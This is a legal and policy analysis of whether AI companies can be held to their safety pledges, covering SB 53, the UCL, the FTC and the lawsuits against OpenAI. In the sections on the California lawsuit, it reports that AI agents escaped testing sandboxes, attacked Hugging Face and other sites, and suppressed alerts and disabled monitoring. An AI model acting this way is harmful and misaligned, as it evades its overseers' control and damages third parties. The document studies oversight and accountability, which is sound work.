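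It is much harder to credit the letter with the fuller reporting in November. Journalists had been criticising Google since April, and the June report came out two months before the letter. New legal duties were also on the way. Stelling and colleagues point out that EU and California law now refer to safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute links five companies' publication of fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines. A company preparing for those laws would have had to improve its reporting even without the letter. The letter may have helped a little, but the laws are the more likely explanation.

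The parliamentarians also lacked the kind of leverage the attorneys general had over OpenAI. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, said while campaigning in 2024 that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By the time of the letter, the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI, so Google had little reason to fear ignoring the signatories. Miller concluded that it was time for "real regulation".

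### What makes a pledge checkable

Outsiders can check a pledge if it names a specific act and a date, and if keeping it produces something they can see. Most of the pledges lack at least one of these three things, as the table shows. It also helps a great deal if someone has the job of checking.

| Pledge | Specific act? | Date? | Something the public can see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House: report on significant new models | Mostly, with contents listed | No | Yes |
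| White House: protect model weights | Partly | No | No |
| Seoul: publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes, the French summit | Yes |
| Seoul: assess risks before deployment | Partly | Yes, before deployment | Only if the company reports it |
| Seoul: explain outsiders' role | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seoul: don't deploy a model above the thresholds | Depends on the company's thresholds | Yes, before deployment | Only if the company reports it |

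The pledge to publish a safety framework is the only one in the table that does well in every column, so researchers can say with confidence that eight companies missed it. But even a pledge this easy to check can be kept by publishing a vague document, as several companies did. A good pledge therefore has to specify what the document must contain, such as thresholds that someone outside the company could measure.

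Neither set of commitments makes anyone responsible for checking whether companies keep them. Wang and colleagues call this a key design flaw in the White House pledges, and suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing on what they have done about each commitment. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its commitments to its actions. That makes checking easier, though the company is still assessing itself.

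Some of the checking would be easy. The UK institute knows when it first had access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a one-line public notice from it in April 2025 would have settled a question that took journalists almost five months. Security pledges are harder to check, because a company that described its defences in detail would help attackers. But under paragraph VII of the Seoul text, companies are already expected to share sensitive details privately with trusted bodies such as their home governments. A government could inspect the defences in confidence and announce only whether the company had kept its promise.

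A checkable pledge might commit a company to publish its safety results within 30 days of giving the public access to a model, and to list every outside tester and the dates each had access. Google's 17-page document on Gemini 2.5 Pro came out 34 days after the public got access and named no testers, so it would have failed both requirements, with no need to argue about what "publicly report" means.

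Fewer companies might sign a pledge like that, since vague wording helps very different companies agree to the same text. Wang and colleagues propose writing separate commitments for different kinds of company. The White House did this in 2024 with its commitments on sexual images made or shared without consent, in which Meta and Microsoft accepted different obligations suited to their platforms.

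## When does breaking a published promise break the law?

Breaking a published promise is illegal if the promise deceived people, or if a statute requires the company to keep it. Deception law covers almost every business, but many AI pledges are too vague for a court to call them false. California's SB 53 avoids that problem for one kind of promise by requiring large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. As of early December 2026, no court appeared to have penalised a leading AI developer on either ground. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI could produce the first ruling.

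### What counts as deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a 1983 policy statement, the FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

The FTC has often applied this test to published policies. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users they could limit their posts to friends while letting apps those friends used collect the same information. Facebook paid no fine, but it accepted an order not to misrepresent its privacy controls. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the order. A first violation of Section 5 usually carries no fine, so the FTC tends to need an order, and then a breach of that order,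 before it can seek one.

Only the FTC can enforce section 5, and its authority over corporations covers only those that operate for their own or their members' profit. It can therefore probably act against OpenAI Group PBC but perhaps not against the OpenAI Foundation.

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) is broader. It bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", as well as misleading advertising. To prove that a practice is "fraudulent", the state only has to show that it is likely to deceive members of the public, which is less than fraud usually requires. A plaintiff can base an "unlawful" claim on a violation of almost any other law. The attorney general and some local prosecutors can seek an injunction, the return of money and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs can seek an injunction or their money back, but not damages or penalties.

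Vague claims usually don't violate either law. Courts call them puffery, reasoning that no sensible buyer relies on a company's claim to be "responsible" or "world-class". Courts have treated published codes of conduct similarly. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after breaking the ethics code the company had promoted, and shareholders sued, claiming the code had misled them. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because the code described how people at the company ought to behave and did not imply that they always did. That was a securities case, but a company facing a consumer claim over its charter would make the same argument. OpenAI's statement that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" would be very hard to prove false.

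Promises about the future are also difficult to enforce because a company that breaks one may have meant it at the time. A plaintiff therefore generally has to show that the company never intended to keep the promise, or that its words described what it was already doing. "We run these tests in an environment with no internet access" is a much better basis for a lawsuit than "We will test our models safely", because a court can compare it with the company's records. The most enforceable promises may therefore be in the technical parts of a safety report, which few campaigners quote.

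A plaintiff must also show that the promise was material, meaning that it was likely to affect customers' decisions. Few people choose a chatbot because of what its maker promised at a summit in Seoul. The argument is easier to make if the company repeats its pledge to customers, particularly businesses deciding whether to let an AI agent into their systems.

### Kasky v. Nike

A campaigner in California has successfully taken a company to court over its public claims about its own conduct. In the 1990s, journalists and labour groups reported that workers making Nike shoes in Asia endured low pay, abuse and dangerous chemicals. Nike replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. It said its contractors obeyed local laws on pay and hours, and that workers earned on average double the local minimum wage.

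Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued Nike in 1998 under the UCL and the state's false advertising law. At the time the UCL let anyone sue on behalf of the general public, and Kasky did not claim that Nike had harmed him.

Nike argued that it was taking part in a political debate and that the First Amendment protected its statements, even if some were wrong. Two lower courts agreed, but the California Supreme Court reversed them in 2002 by four votes to three. It held that a company's statements are commercial speech when they make factual claims about its own products or operations to likely customers. A state can punish commercial speech that is false or misleading. Nike's letters to universities fitted the court's description well, because universities buy a lot of sportswear.

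The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, then dismissed it in 2003 without deciding it. Nike settled that September by agreeing to pay $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories. No court decided whether Nike's statements were false.

The ruling should help anyone who sues an AI developer over its claims about safety testing, since those are factual claims about its own operations. The intended audience is more debatable. OpenAI could say it writes its safety reports for researchers and policymakers, but it publishes many of them when it launches a product, and corporate customers have good reason to read them.

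A serious objection to this kind of lawsuit is that it can discourage companies from publishing information. Nike could be sued for its mistakes, while its critics faced little legal risk for theirs. Nike cited the ruling when it decided not to publish its corporate responsibility report for 2002. An AI developer that fears similar lawsuits might publish less about its safety tests, and deception law would rarely force it to publish accurate reports, though it can punish false ones.

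### What Proposition 64 left for campaigners

California voters ended lawsuits like Kasky's in November 2004 by passing Proposition 64. Some lawyers had been using the UCL to extract settlements from small businesses over trivial violations. Under the measure, a private plaintiff must have "suffered injury in fact" and "lost money or property" because of the practice she complains about, which Kasky could not have shown. This requirement does not apply to the attorney general.

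A customer can still meet the requirement to have lost money. In a 2011 case about locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts, the California Supreme Court held that buyers had lost money if they would not have bought the locks without the label, even if the locks worked perfectly. A ChatGPT subscriber could make the same argument about a false safety claim, but she would have to show that she relied on the claim when she paid. Someone who uses the free version would have trouble showing that she had lost any money.

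Campaign groups may also be able to sue by counting their staff's time as lost property. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent some 200 hours responding to an Aetna policy that the association thought harmed its members' patients. Staff time can count if the organisation diverted it from other work to protect an existing mission and did not spend it preparing the lawsuit.

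Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, is now trying this argument against OpenAI. It sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC under the UCL on 29 September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, other groups and the public about the attack on Hugging Face, and have given three such briefings. It wants injunctions, including one against accessing other people's computers without permission, and is not seeking damages. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

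LASST claims that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, so its case does not depend on any promise. But if the court accepts that LASST has standing, another group could rely on the same kind of injury to sue over a misleading safety pledge. OpenAI can argue that an advocacy group is only doing its normal work when it briefs people about AI incidents. LASST's "dozens of hours" are also fewer than the doctors' association reported, though the California Supreme Court did not set a minimum.

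### What SB 53 adds

Under SB 53, the state can hold a developer to its safety framework without showing that anyone was misled. The main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover the risks of using models inside the company as well as releasing them.

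SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they are following their frameworks. A developer has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. That defence does not cover breaking the framework itself, so a developer that honestly misread its framework could still be liable for not following it.

The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A fine of that size would matter little to OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion in June 2026, unless a court counted many violations. But OpenAI could still lose a lot of business if it were found to have broken its own safety rules. A private plaintiff with standing might try to use an SB 53 violation as the "unlawful" practice in a UCL claim and ask for an injunction,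 but no court seems to have decided whether that would work.

SB 53's bigger weakness is that each developer still writes the rules it has to follow. As a result, the law punishes a company that breaks a firm promise more readily than a company that never makes one.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and its maximum fine rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply to companies whether or not they sign it. Companies can sign the code to show compliance, and those that do must give the European Commission's AI Office their safety frameworks and reports on their most capable models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine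 providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, 3% would be $900 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

| Law | What the enforcer must show | Who can enforce it | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | A material claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers, or an unfair practice | The FTC | An order to stop, then fines for breaking it |
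| California's UCL | An unlawful or unfair practice, or one likely to deceive the public | The attorney general, some local prosecutors, and people or groups that lost money or property | An injunction, money back, and up to $2,500 per violation in public cases |
| SB 53 | A developer broke its framework or made a materially misleading statement about it | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
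| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | New York's attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | A breach of the Act, with the code as a guide to compliance | The European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework requires safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards.

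The two sides disagree about when those safeguards apply. The Midas Project thinks a high cybersecurity rating is enough to require them. OpenAI says a model needs them only if it has high cybersecurity risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI used the phrase "in conjunction with" in the safety report it published with the model. It told Fortune that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the report was meant to clarify it.

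OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to carry out a plan of its own. But SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it published, even if it meant to write something different. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. That seems right, since OpenAI wrote the framework, had a month under the new law to notice the problem, and resolved the ambiguity in its own favour when it released the model.

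If a court accepted OpenAI's reading, it would still have to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI says that indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts indicate that it did not, but admits that it has no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project points out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, which is a reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion. However, a model can lead a benchmark and still fall short of the level of autonomy that OpenAI had in mind.

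The ambiguity probably protects OpenAI better against a charge of making misleading statements than against a charge of breaking its framework. If OpenAI's reading was reasonable, so was its public claim to have complied. A judge who preferred the Midas Project's reading could still find that OpenAI had released the model without required safeguards.

The Midas Project cannot take the dispute to court under SB 53. The attorney general's office told Fortune in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. Ten months later, there was no public sign that it had acted on the complaint. It may have investigated and found nothing, or decided that an ambiguous sentence would make a bad first case. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought a violation would be embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He summed up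 the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He accused them of violating California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and creating a public nuisance.

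The unfair competition claim relies partly on OpenAI's public statements about safety. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and tested them in sandboxes (isolated environments) strong enough to stop them from breaking out. The state calls these assurances misleading. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models during tests, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and did not follow its own internal policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, adds that one of those policies was the continuous monitoring called for in the Preparedness Framework.

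The assurance of constant oversight will be easier to challenge than the word "robust," which OpenAI can dismiss as puffery. Constant oversight is a factual claim, and OpenAI admitted in August that it had not been running its systems for monitoring models' reasoning on the tests that led to the attack. The state will still need to produce OpenAI's exact words and show that they covered internal research as well as released products, because a statement about monitoring ChatGPT does not necessarily apply to the company's experiments.

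The public nuisance claim doesn't depend on a promise. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a considerable number of people. Lawyers traditionally used it against things like blocked roads and polluted rivers, but California's courts have broadened it. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous, and they later agreed to pay $305 million.

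California has to show that OpenAI's testing is a continuing danger, because the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, whereas lead paint was still on people's walls when that case reached court. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, lists other incidents in the complaint, at the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, notes that the attorney general also cited OpenAI's report in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The report helps the state's case because it came after OpenAI had promised to tighten its safeguards.

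California is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, end the alleged nuisance and give up profits from the conduct. It also wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted only 80 losses of control, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million Californians who saw a misleading assurance. A total somewhere in between is more likely, since judges have a lot of discretion over both the count and the amount. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

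The claim for penalties from the Foundation is somewhat odd because a fine would reduce assets that belong to a charitable purpose the attorney general is supposed to protect. An order to supervise the company better would make more sense for the Foundation than a large fine.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misbehaviour by its agents, and would keep working with the attorney general.

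The other labs' problems might help OpenAI against the nuisance claim, if it can show that its precautions were normal for the industry. They don't help much against the deception claim, because if every lab knew that agents could escape from a sandbox, OpenAI had less excuse for telling people that its own sandboxes were secure. Its later improvements may persuade a judge that an injunction is unnecessary, but they don't change whether its earlier statements were true when it made them.

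### Why consumer and nuisance law?

The complaint's title page cites only the UCL and the Civil Code section that lets public officials act against a nuisance, not SB 53, charity law or the California memorandum. The penalty of $2,500 per violation comes from the UCL. SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because breaking it would be an "unlawful" business practice under the UCL. The alleged failure to carry out the Preparedness Framework's monitoring is the sort of conduct that SB 53 prohibits.

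The attorney general hasn't publicly explained the choice, but there are good reasons for it. SB 53 provides for fines, but he evidently wants a court to change how OpenAI tests its models. A claim under SB 53 would also depend heavily on the wording of OpenAI's framework, and after the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, he could expect OpenAI to find an ambiguity in it. Under the UCL, what the public would have understood from OpenAI's statements matters much more than OpenAI's private understanding of its framework.

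Under charity law, he would have needed evidence of which directors made the safety decisions and why, and he may not yet have it. The California memorandum also contains no specific promise to monitor internal tests, so even a court willing to enforce every paragraph of it might not have ordered what he wants.

*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes him comparing AI to cars and toys: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards." That argument would apply equally to Google or Anthropic, neither of which was ever a charity. Other states can also copy it more easily, since they have their own consumer laws but don't supervise OpenAI's nonprofit.

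The drawback is that OpenAI's mission plays little part in the case. A judge could order OpenAI to build better sandboxes without deciding whether its directors put humanity before profit. But the case may produce evidence on that question. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state blames a culture at OpenAI that put growth ahead of safety. The state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over documents and its executives to answer questions under oath. If those documents showed that directors had approved unmonitored tests to meet a launch date, the attorney general could use them to enforce the memorandum.

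### Florida, the 42 states and the FTC

Florida had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT five months earlier, on 1 June 2026. The case is more about harm to users than the testing of experimental models, but it also accuses OpenAI of lying about safety. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI and Altman suppressed internal warnings and assured users that a dangerous product was safe.

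*Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* lists ten counts. The two that deal most directly with safety claims are deceptive practices under Florida's consumer law and fraudulent misrepresentation. Fraudulent misrepresentation is harder to prove because Florida must show that OpenAI knew its claims were false or made them recklessly, and the internal warnings would be important evidence of that. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation, four times the maximum under California's UCL. Florida also named Altman as a defendant, so he could be personally liable.

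Florida may be relying on one unusually specific promise. In July 2023 OpenAI said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling AI much smarter than humans. Tokenfeed, an anonymous and not very reliable site, reports in *Florida sues OpenAI for building something that works too well* that Florida accuses OpenAI of giving safety only 1% to 2% of its computing power. If so, the accusation is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI promised a share of what it had in 2023, and 20% of that would be only 2% of a supply ten times as large. OpenAI also has until July 2027 to keep the promise. Florida would do better to show that OpenAI never planned to provide the computing power, or that it gave up on the promise without telling anyone.

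In September Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. That request goes well beyond correcting misleading statements. A judge who thought OpenAI had exaggerated ChatGPT's safety could order it to stop and still refuse to put an outsider in charge of its research. According to Boone, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT by the time California filed its case, mostly over harm to children and dangerous advice.

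The investigation by 42 state attorneys general has less to do with safety pledges, at least on the public evidence. Stan reports that New York subpoenaed documents on advertising, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, health data, the treatment of children and older people, and internal policies. Those policies could show that what OpenAI told the public differed from what it told its staff. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would cooperate.

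The FTC could do the most to hold developers across the industry to their safety promises, because its authority is nationwide and it is looking at several of them together. In late September 2026, it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. To prove deception, it would have to compare the safety documents it demanded from OpenAI and Anthropic in October with what the companies had told their customers. The demand for documents does not mean the FTC will sue, and it has not publicly accused either company of breaking a safety promise.

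If the FTC did find deception, the most likely first result would be an order like Facebook's, with little or no fine. Such an order could still be useful, because it could prohibit the company from misrepresenting how it tests and monitors its models, last twenty years, and carry a fine of more than $50,000 for each violation. The FTC could then seek fines for a false claim in a safety report, even if nobody had thought of the model when the company signed the order.

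## What stops a company from rewriting its promises?

Very little usually stops a company from rewriting its promises. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote or replaced important commitments between February 2025 and May 2026, and none of them needed permission from a court or a government official. The OpenAI Charter is harder to remove than most pledges because OpenAI promised California that it would publish the charter, but that promise may not oblige OpenAI to follow it.

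| Document | What the company did | What the change took |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI principles, February 2025 | Removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance | An edit to a web page |
| OpenAI's tax return, released November 2025 | Shortened its mission and dropped "safely" | A new answer on a form |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Made its promise to pause depend on its competitors | Approval by its board |
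| OpenAI's principles, April 2026 | Issued new principles without the stop-and-assist clause | A new web page |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Wrote a narrower safety framework for regulators | A new document |

### Pledges that a company can delete

In 2018, Google listed four kinds of AI it would not design or deploy, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms. Google called its principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". But CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not specify how anyone would hold the company to them. A later copy of Google's *AI Principles* added that "this list may evolve".

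In February 2025 Google replaced the list with three broad aims, announced in its *Responsible AI*. Two of the four exclusions survived in a softer form, since Google still says it will weigh benefits against risks and respect international law and human rights. Google dropped the pledges on weapons and surveillance without mentioning either in the announcement. Its reasons for the change were that billions of people now use AI, that other bodies have published standards, and that there is "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", in which democracies should lead and companies should support national security. Only the last reason comes close to explaining why Google dropped the weapons pledge.

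Deception law offers campaigners little help here. It can apply to a company that breaks a promise it is still advertising, but a company that withdraws the promise first is no longer making the claim. The main exception protects people who gave the company something before the promise changed. In 2004 the FTC accused Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, of changing its privacy policy and applying the new terms to data it had collected under the old ones. This exception probably doesn't cover Google's weapons pledge, because few if any customers gave the company anything in return for it.

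OpenAI dropped "safely" from the mission statement in its annual tax return, a form that few people read. In *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared the returns for 2016 to 2024 and found the word in only two of them. OpenAI added it for 2022, when it described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It kept that wording for 2023 and cut the whole statement to one sentence for 2024. Earlier returns had mentioned "safe AI technology", so safety had been in the statement in some form since 2016.

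OpenAI explained that the "words and approach changed to serve the same goal" (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). The edit did not change the legal mission in the certificate of incorporation, which *Not For Private Gain* had already quoted without "safely" in April 2025. The Charter has worded the mission the same way since at least 2019.

Ebrahim, the management scholar who noticed that OpenAI had deleted "safely" from its mission, argues in *Does AI serve society or shareholders* that it will be hard to hold the company's boards accountable for safety when the mission doesn't mention it. OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety questions, so its wording matters. A director who sincerely believed that a fast release would do humanity the most good could approve it, and critics could no longer cite the word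 "safely" in objecting. The mission also lost the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", a change that attracted less attention but may indicate just as much about the company's priorities.

Changing the PBC's legal mission would be harder because of the California memorandum's rules on approval and notice. The memorandum does not explicitly require notice if the Foundation amends its own mission, but the two missions must be identical, so changing one would require changing the other. xAI had no such check when it gave up its public benefit status.

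### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Its first version defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level would require, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. That was a serious promise, because the company could lose its position in the market if it paused.

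Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and made the promise conditional. According to the law firm Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026), Anthropic would no longer commit to unilaterally delaying potentially dangerous work if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic (2026) presented the new policy as more transparent and accountable, and the policy does provide for risk reports and outside reviewers. The public could learn more about a dangerous model from these, but they don't stop Anthropic from building one.

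Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also quotes a board member who preferred responding flexibly over "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

Anthropic never gave up the power to change its own commitments. Under the old policy, its board could approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company had to publish the new text before it took effect. The trust can elect most of the board, but it did not prevent this revision.

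thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Strictly speaking, changing a policy by its own procedure is different from breaking it. But the outsiders are right that a promise to pause isn't worth much if the company can cancel it when a pause becomes expensive.

Anthropic has also revised the policy often. Its version list shows three more versions between April and late May 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed on 8 July. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, which makes small changes easy to find, though it lists no marked-up copy for version 3.0. Anyone who accuses Anthropic of breaking its policy now has to check which version applied at the time of the alleged breach.

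### Does the Charter still bind OpenAI?

On 26 April 2026, OpenAI published a new set of principles under its chief executive's name. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It does not mention stepping aside for another project, as Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) points out. The closest it comes is saying that OpenAI expects it will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could mean a pause, but OpenAI would decide when to pause and could resume competing afterwards.

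Altman justifies changing course by saying that OpenAI has to update its views as it learns. He recalls that the company was once nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, and calls this "a misplaced worry". He also promises to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". But the page with that promise doesn't mention the Charter or explain why the stop-and-assist clause is missing.

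caput, in *Their principles*, a newsletter commentary, declares the clause "gone". It isn't. The 2018 text was still on OpenAI's website in early December 2026, clause included, under a line that says the Charter describes the principles "we use to execute on OpenAI’s mission". But in a policy agenda published in June, OpenAI (2026) said that its work "is guided by five core principles", and they were Altman's five. OpenAI therefore has two sets of principles in public and seems to treat the newer one as current.

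The Charter used to have more legal force. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* quotes the operating agreement of OpenAI's old capped-profit company, under which the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The restructuring replaced that company with the PBC, whose certificate does not contain the stop-and-assist clause.

The remaining duty, under the memorandum, is to publish the Charter as the principles the PBC "will use". OpenAI could claim to meet that duty by leaving the Charter's web page up.

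The memorandum gives the attorney general a reasonable answer to that. It calls its numbered terms "Representations" and states that OpenAI "asserted" them to be true and accurate in all material respects. If OpenAI told him that it would use the Charter's principles and now uses five others, he could argue that it misled him or has stopped doing what it said it would. He could cite the April principles and the June agenda as evidence. OpenAI would reply that the two sets of principles are compatible, and for most of the Charter that is true. For instance, both favour spreading the benefits of AI widely and oppose concentrated power.

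They differ most on the stop-and-assist clause, but even there OpenAI has not said it would refuse to step aside. So the duty to publish probably doesn't let anyone force OpenAI to carry out the clause, though it would make openly repudiating it risky.

OpenAI might also try to publish an edited Charter. The memorandum refers to the Charter "as published at" a web address, which doesn't expressly rule out later edits. A judge would probably still take this to mean the version that existed when both sides signed, since otherwise OpenAI could satisfy the paragraph by publishing a blank page. OpenAI would need the attorney general's agreement to drop the text safely.

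### Has a rival already triggered the clause?

In March 2026, a month before the new principles came out, critics argued that the clause's condition had been met and that OpenAI should stop competing. The argument is worth taking seriously because several people in the industry, including Altman, expected AGI soon. According to Not For Private Gain, he said AGI would "probably get developed during this president’s term", which ends in January 2029.

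Short timelines aren't enough, though. OpenAI promised in the Charter to step aside if another project "comes close to building AGI before we do", so the critics need to show that a particular rival is ahead. A better score on some benchmarks would not prove that, since the Charter defines AGI by performance at most economically valuable work. Not For Private Gain reported that by September 2026, Altman expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he was right, AGI was near, but OpenAI might well be first.

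The rival must also be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". Anthropic was the obvious candidate, but it had just weakened its promise to pause. OpenAI could argue that this disqualified Anthropic, though OpenAI is not in a strong position to call a rival careless. Google DeepMind would face similar objections.

Even a project that clearly qualified for OpenAI's help would have to want it, and the Charter gives its two-year trigger only as an example. An agreement for one leading developer to stop competing with another might also raise antitrust problems.

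The critics therefore have a stronger case for demanding an explanation than for alleging a breach. OpenAI could say which projects it considers value-aligned, who would estimate their chances and what assistance would involve, and it would presumably have some idea of the answers by now if it meant to keep the promise.

### OpenAI's two safety frameworks

OpenAI last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In May 2026 it added a Frontier Governance Framework, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, and kept the older framework in effect. OpenAI can face penalties under SB 53 for violating the new framework. Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a "watered-down version" of the older one and lists four differences between the two.

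| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models with critical capabilities | Stop further development | No equivalent commitment |
| Outside experts | Work with them on evaluations and tests of safeguards | OpenAI "may" seek their input |
| Safety Advisory Group, an internal body | Responsible for judging risks and safeguards | No equivalent role |
| Models used inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly outside its scope |

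The last difference matters most after the attack on Hugging Face, which came from models OpenAI was testing internally. It may also be a weakness in OpenAI's compliance with SB 53, which requires frameworks to address catastrophic risks from internal use.

In February, the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed OpenAI how much trouble a detailed framework could cause under SB 53. Three months later, it had a separate document for regulators. The timing suggests a connection, but the EU's powers to fine developers were also due to start in August, and a company that has to satisfy two regulators might reasonably want one text for both. Anthropic had separated its commitments in December 2025, when it published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

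Splitting the commitments doesn't entirely free OpenAI from the older framework, because a company can deceive people about a policy even if no statute requires it to follow that policy. California's lawsuit already cites the monitoring that the older framework calls for.

OpenAI has also had trouble because it did not rewrite the older framework in time. It had promised to review the framework at least once a year and to add safeguards for the most dangerous models before building one. In the summer of 2026, it rated Astra, a model it was preparing to release, as having critical hacking capabilities. By September, the framework still contained no safeguards for that level. OpenAI had paused some training and announced new precautions, but it was working out those precautions after it had already built the model they were meant for.

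SB 53 doesn't prevent a company from weakening its framework. A developer that makes a material change has to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. This stops it from making the change secretly, but the attorney general has no power to reject bad reasons.

### Does enforcement teach companies to promise less?

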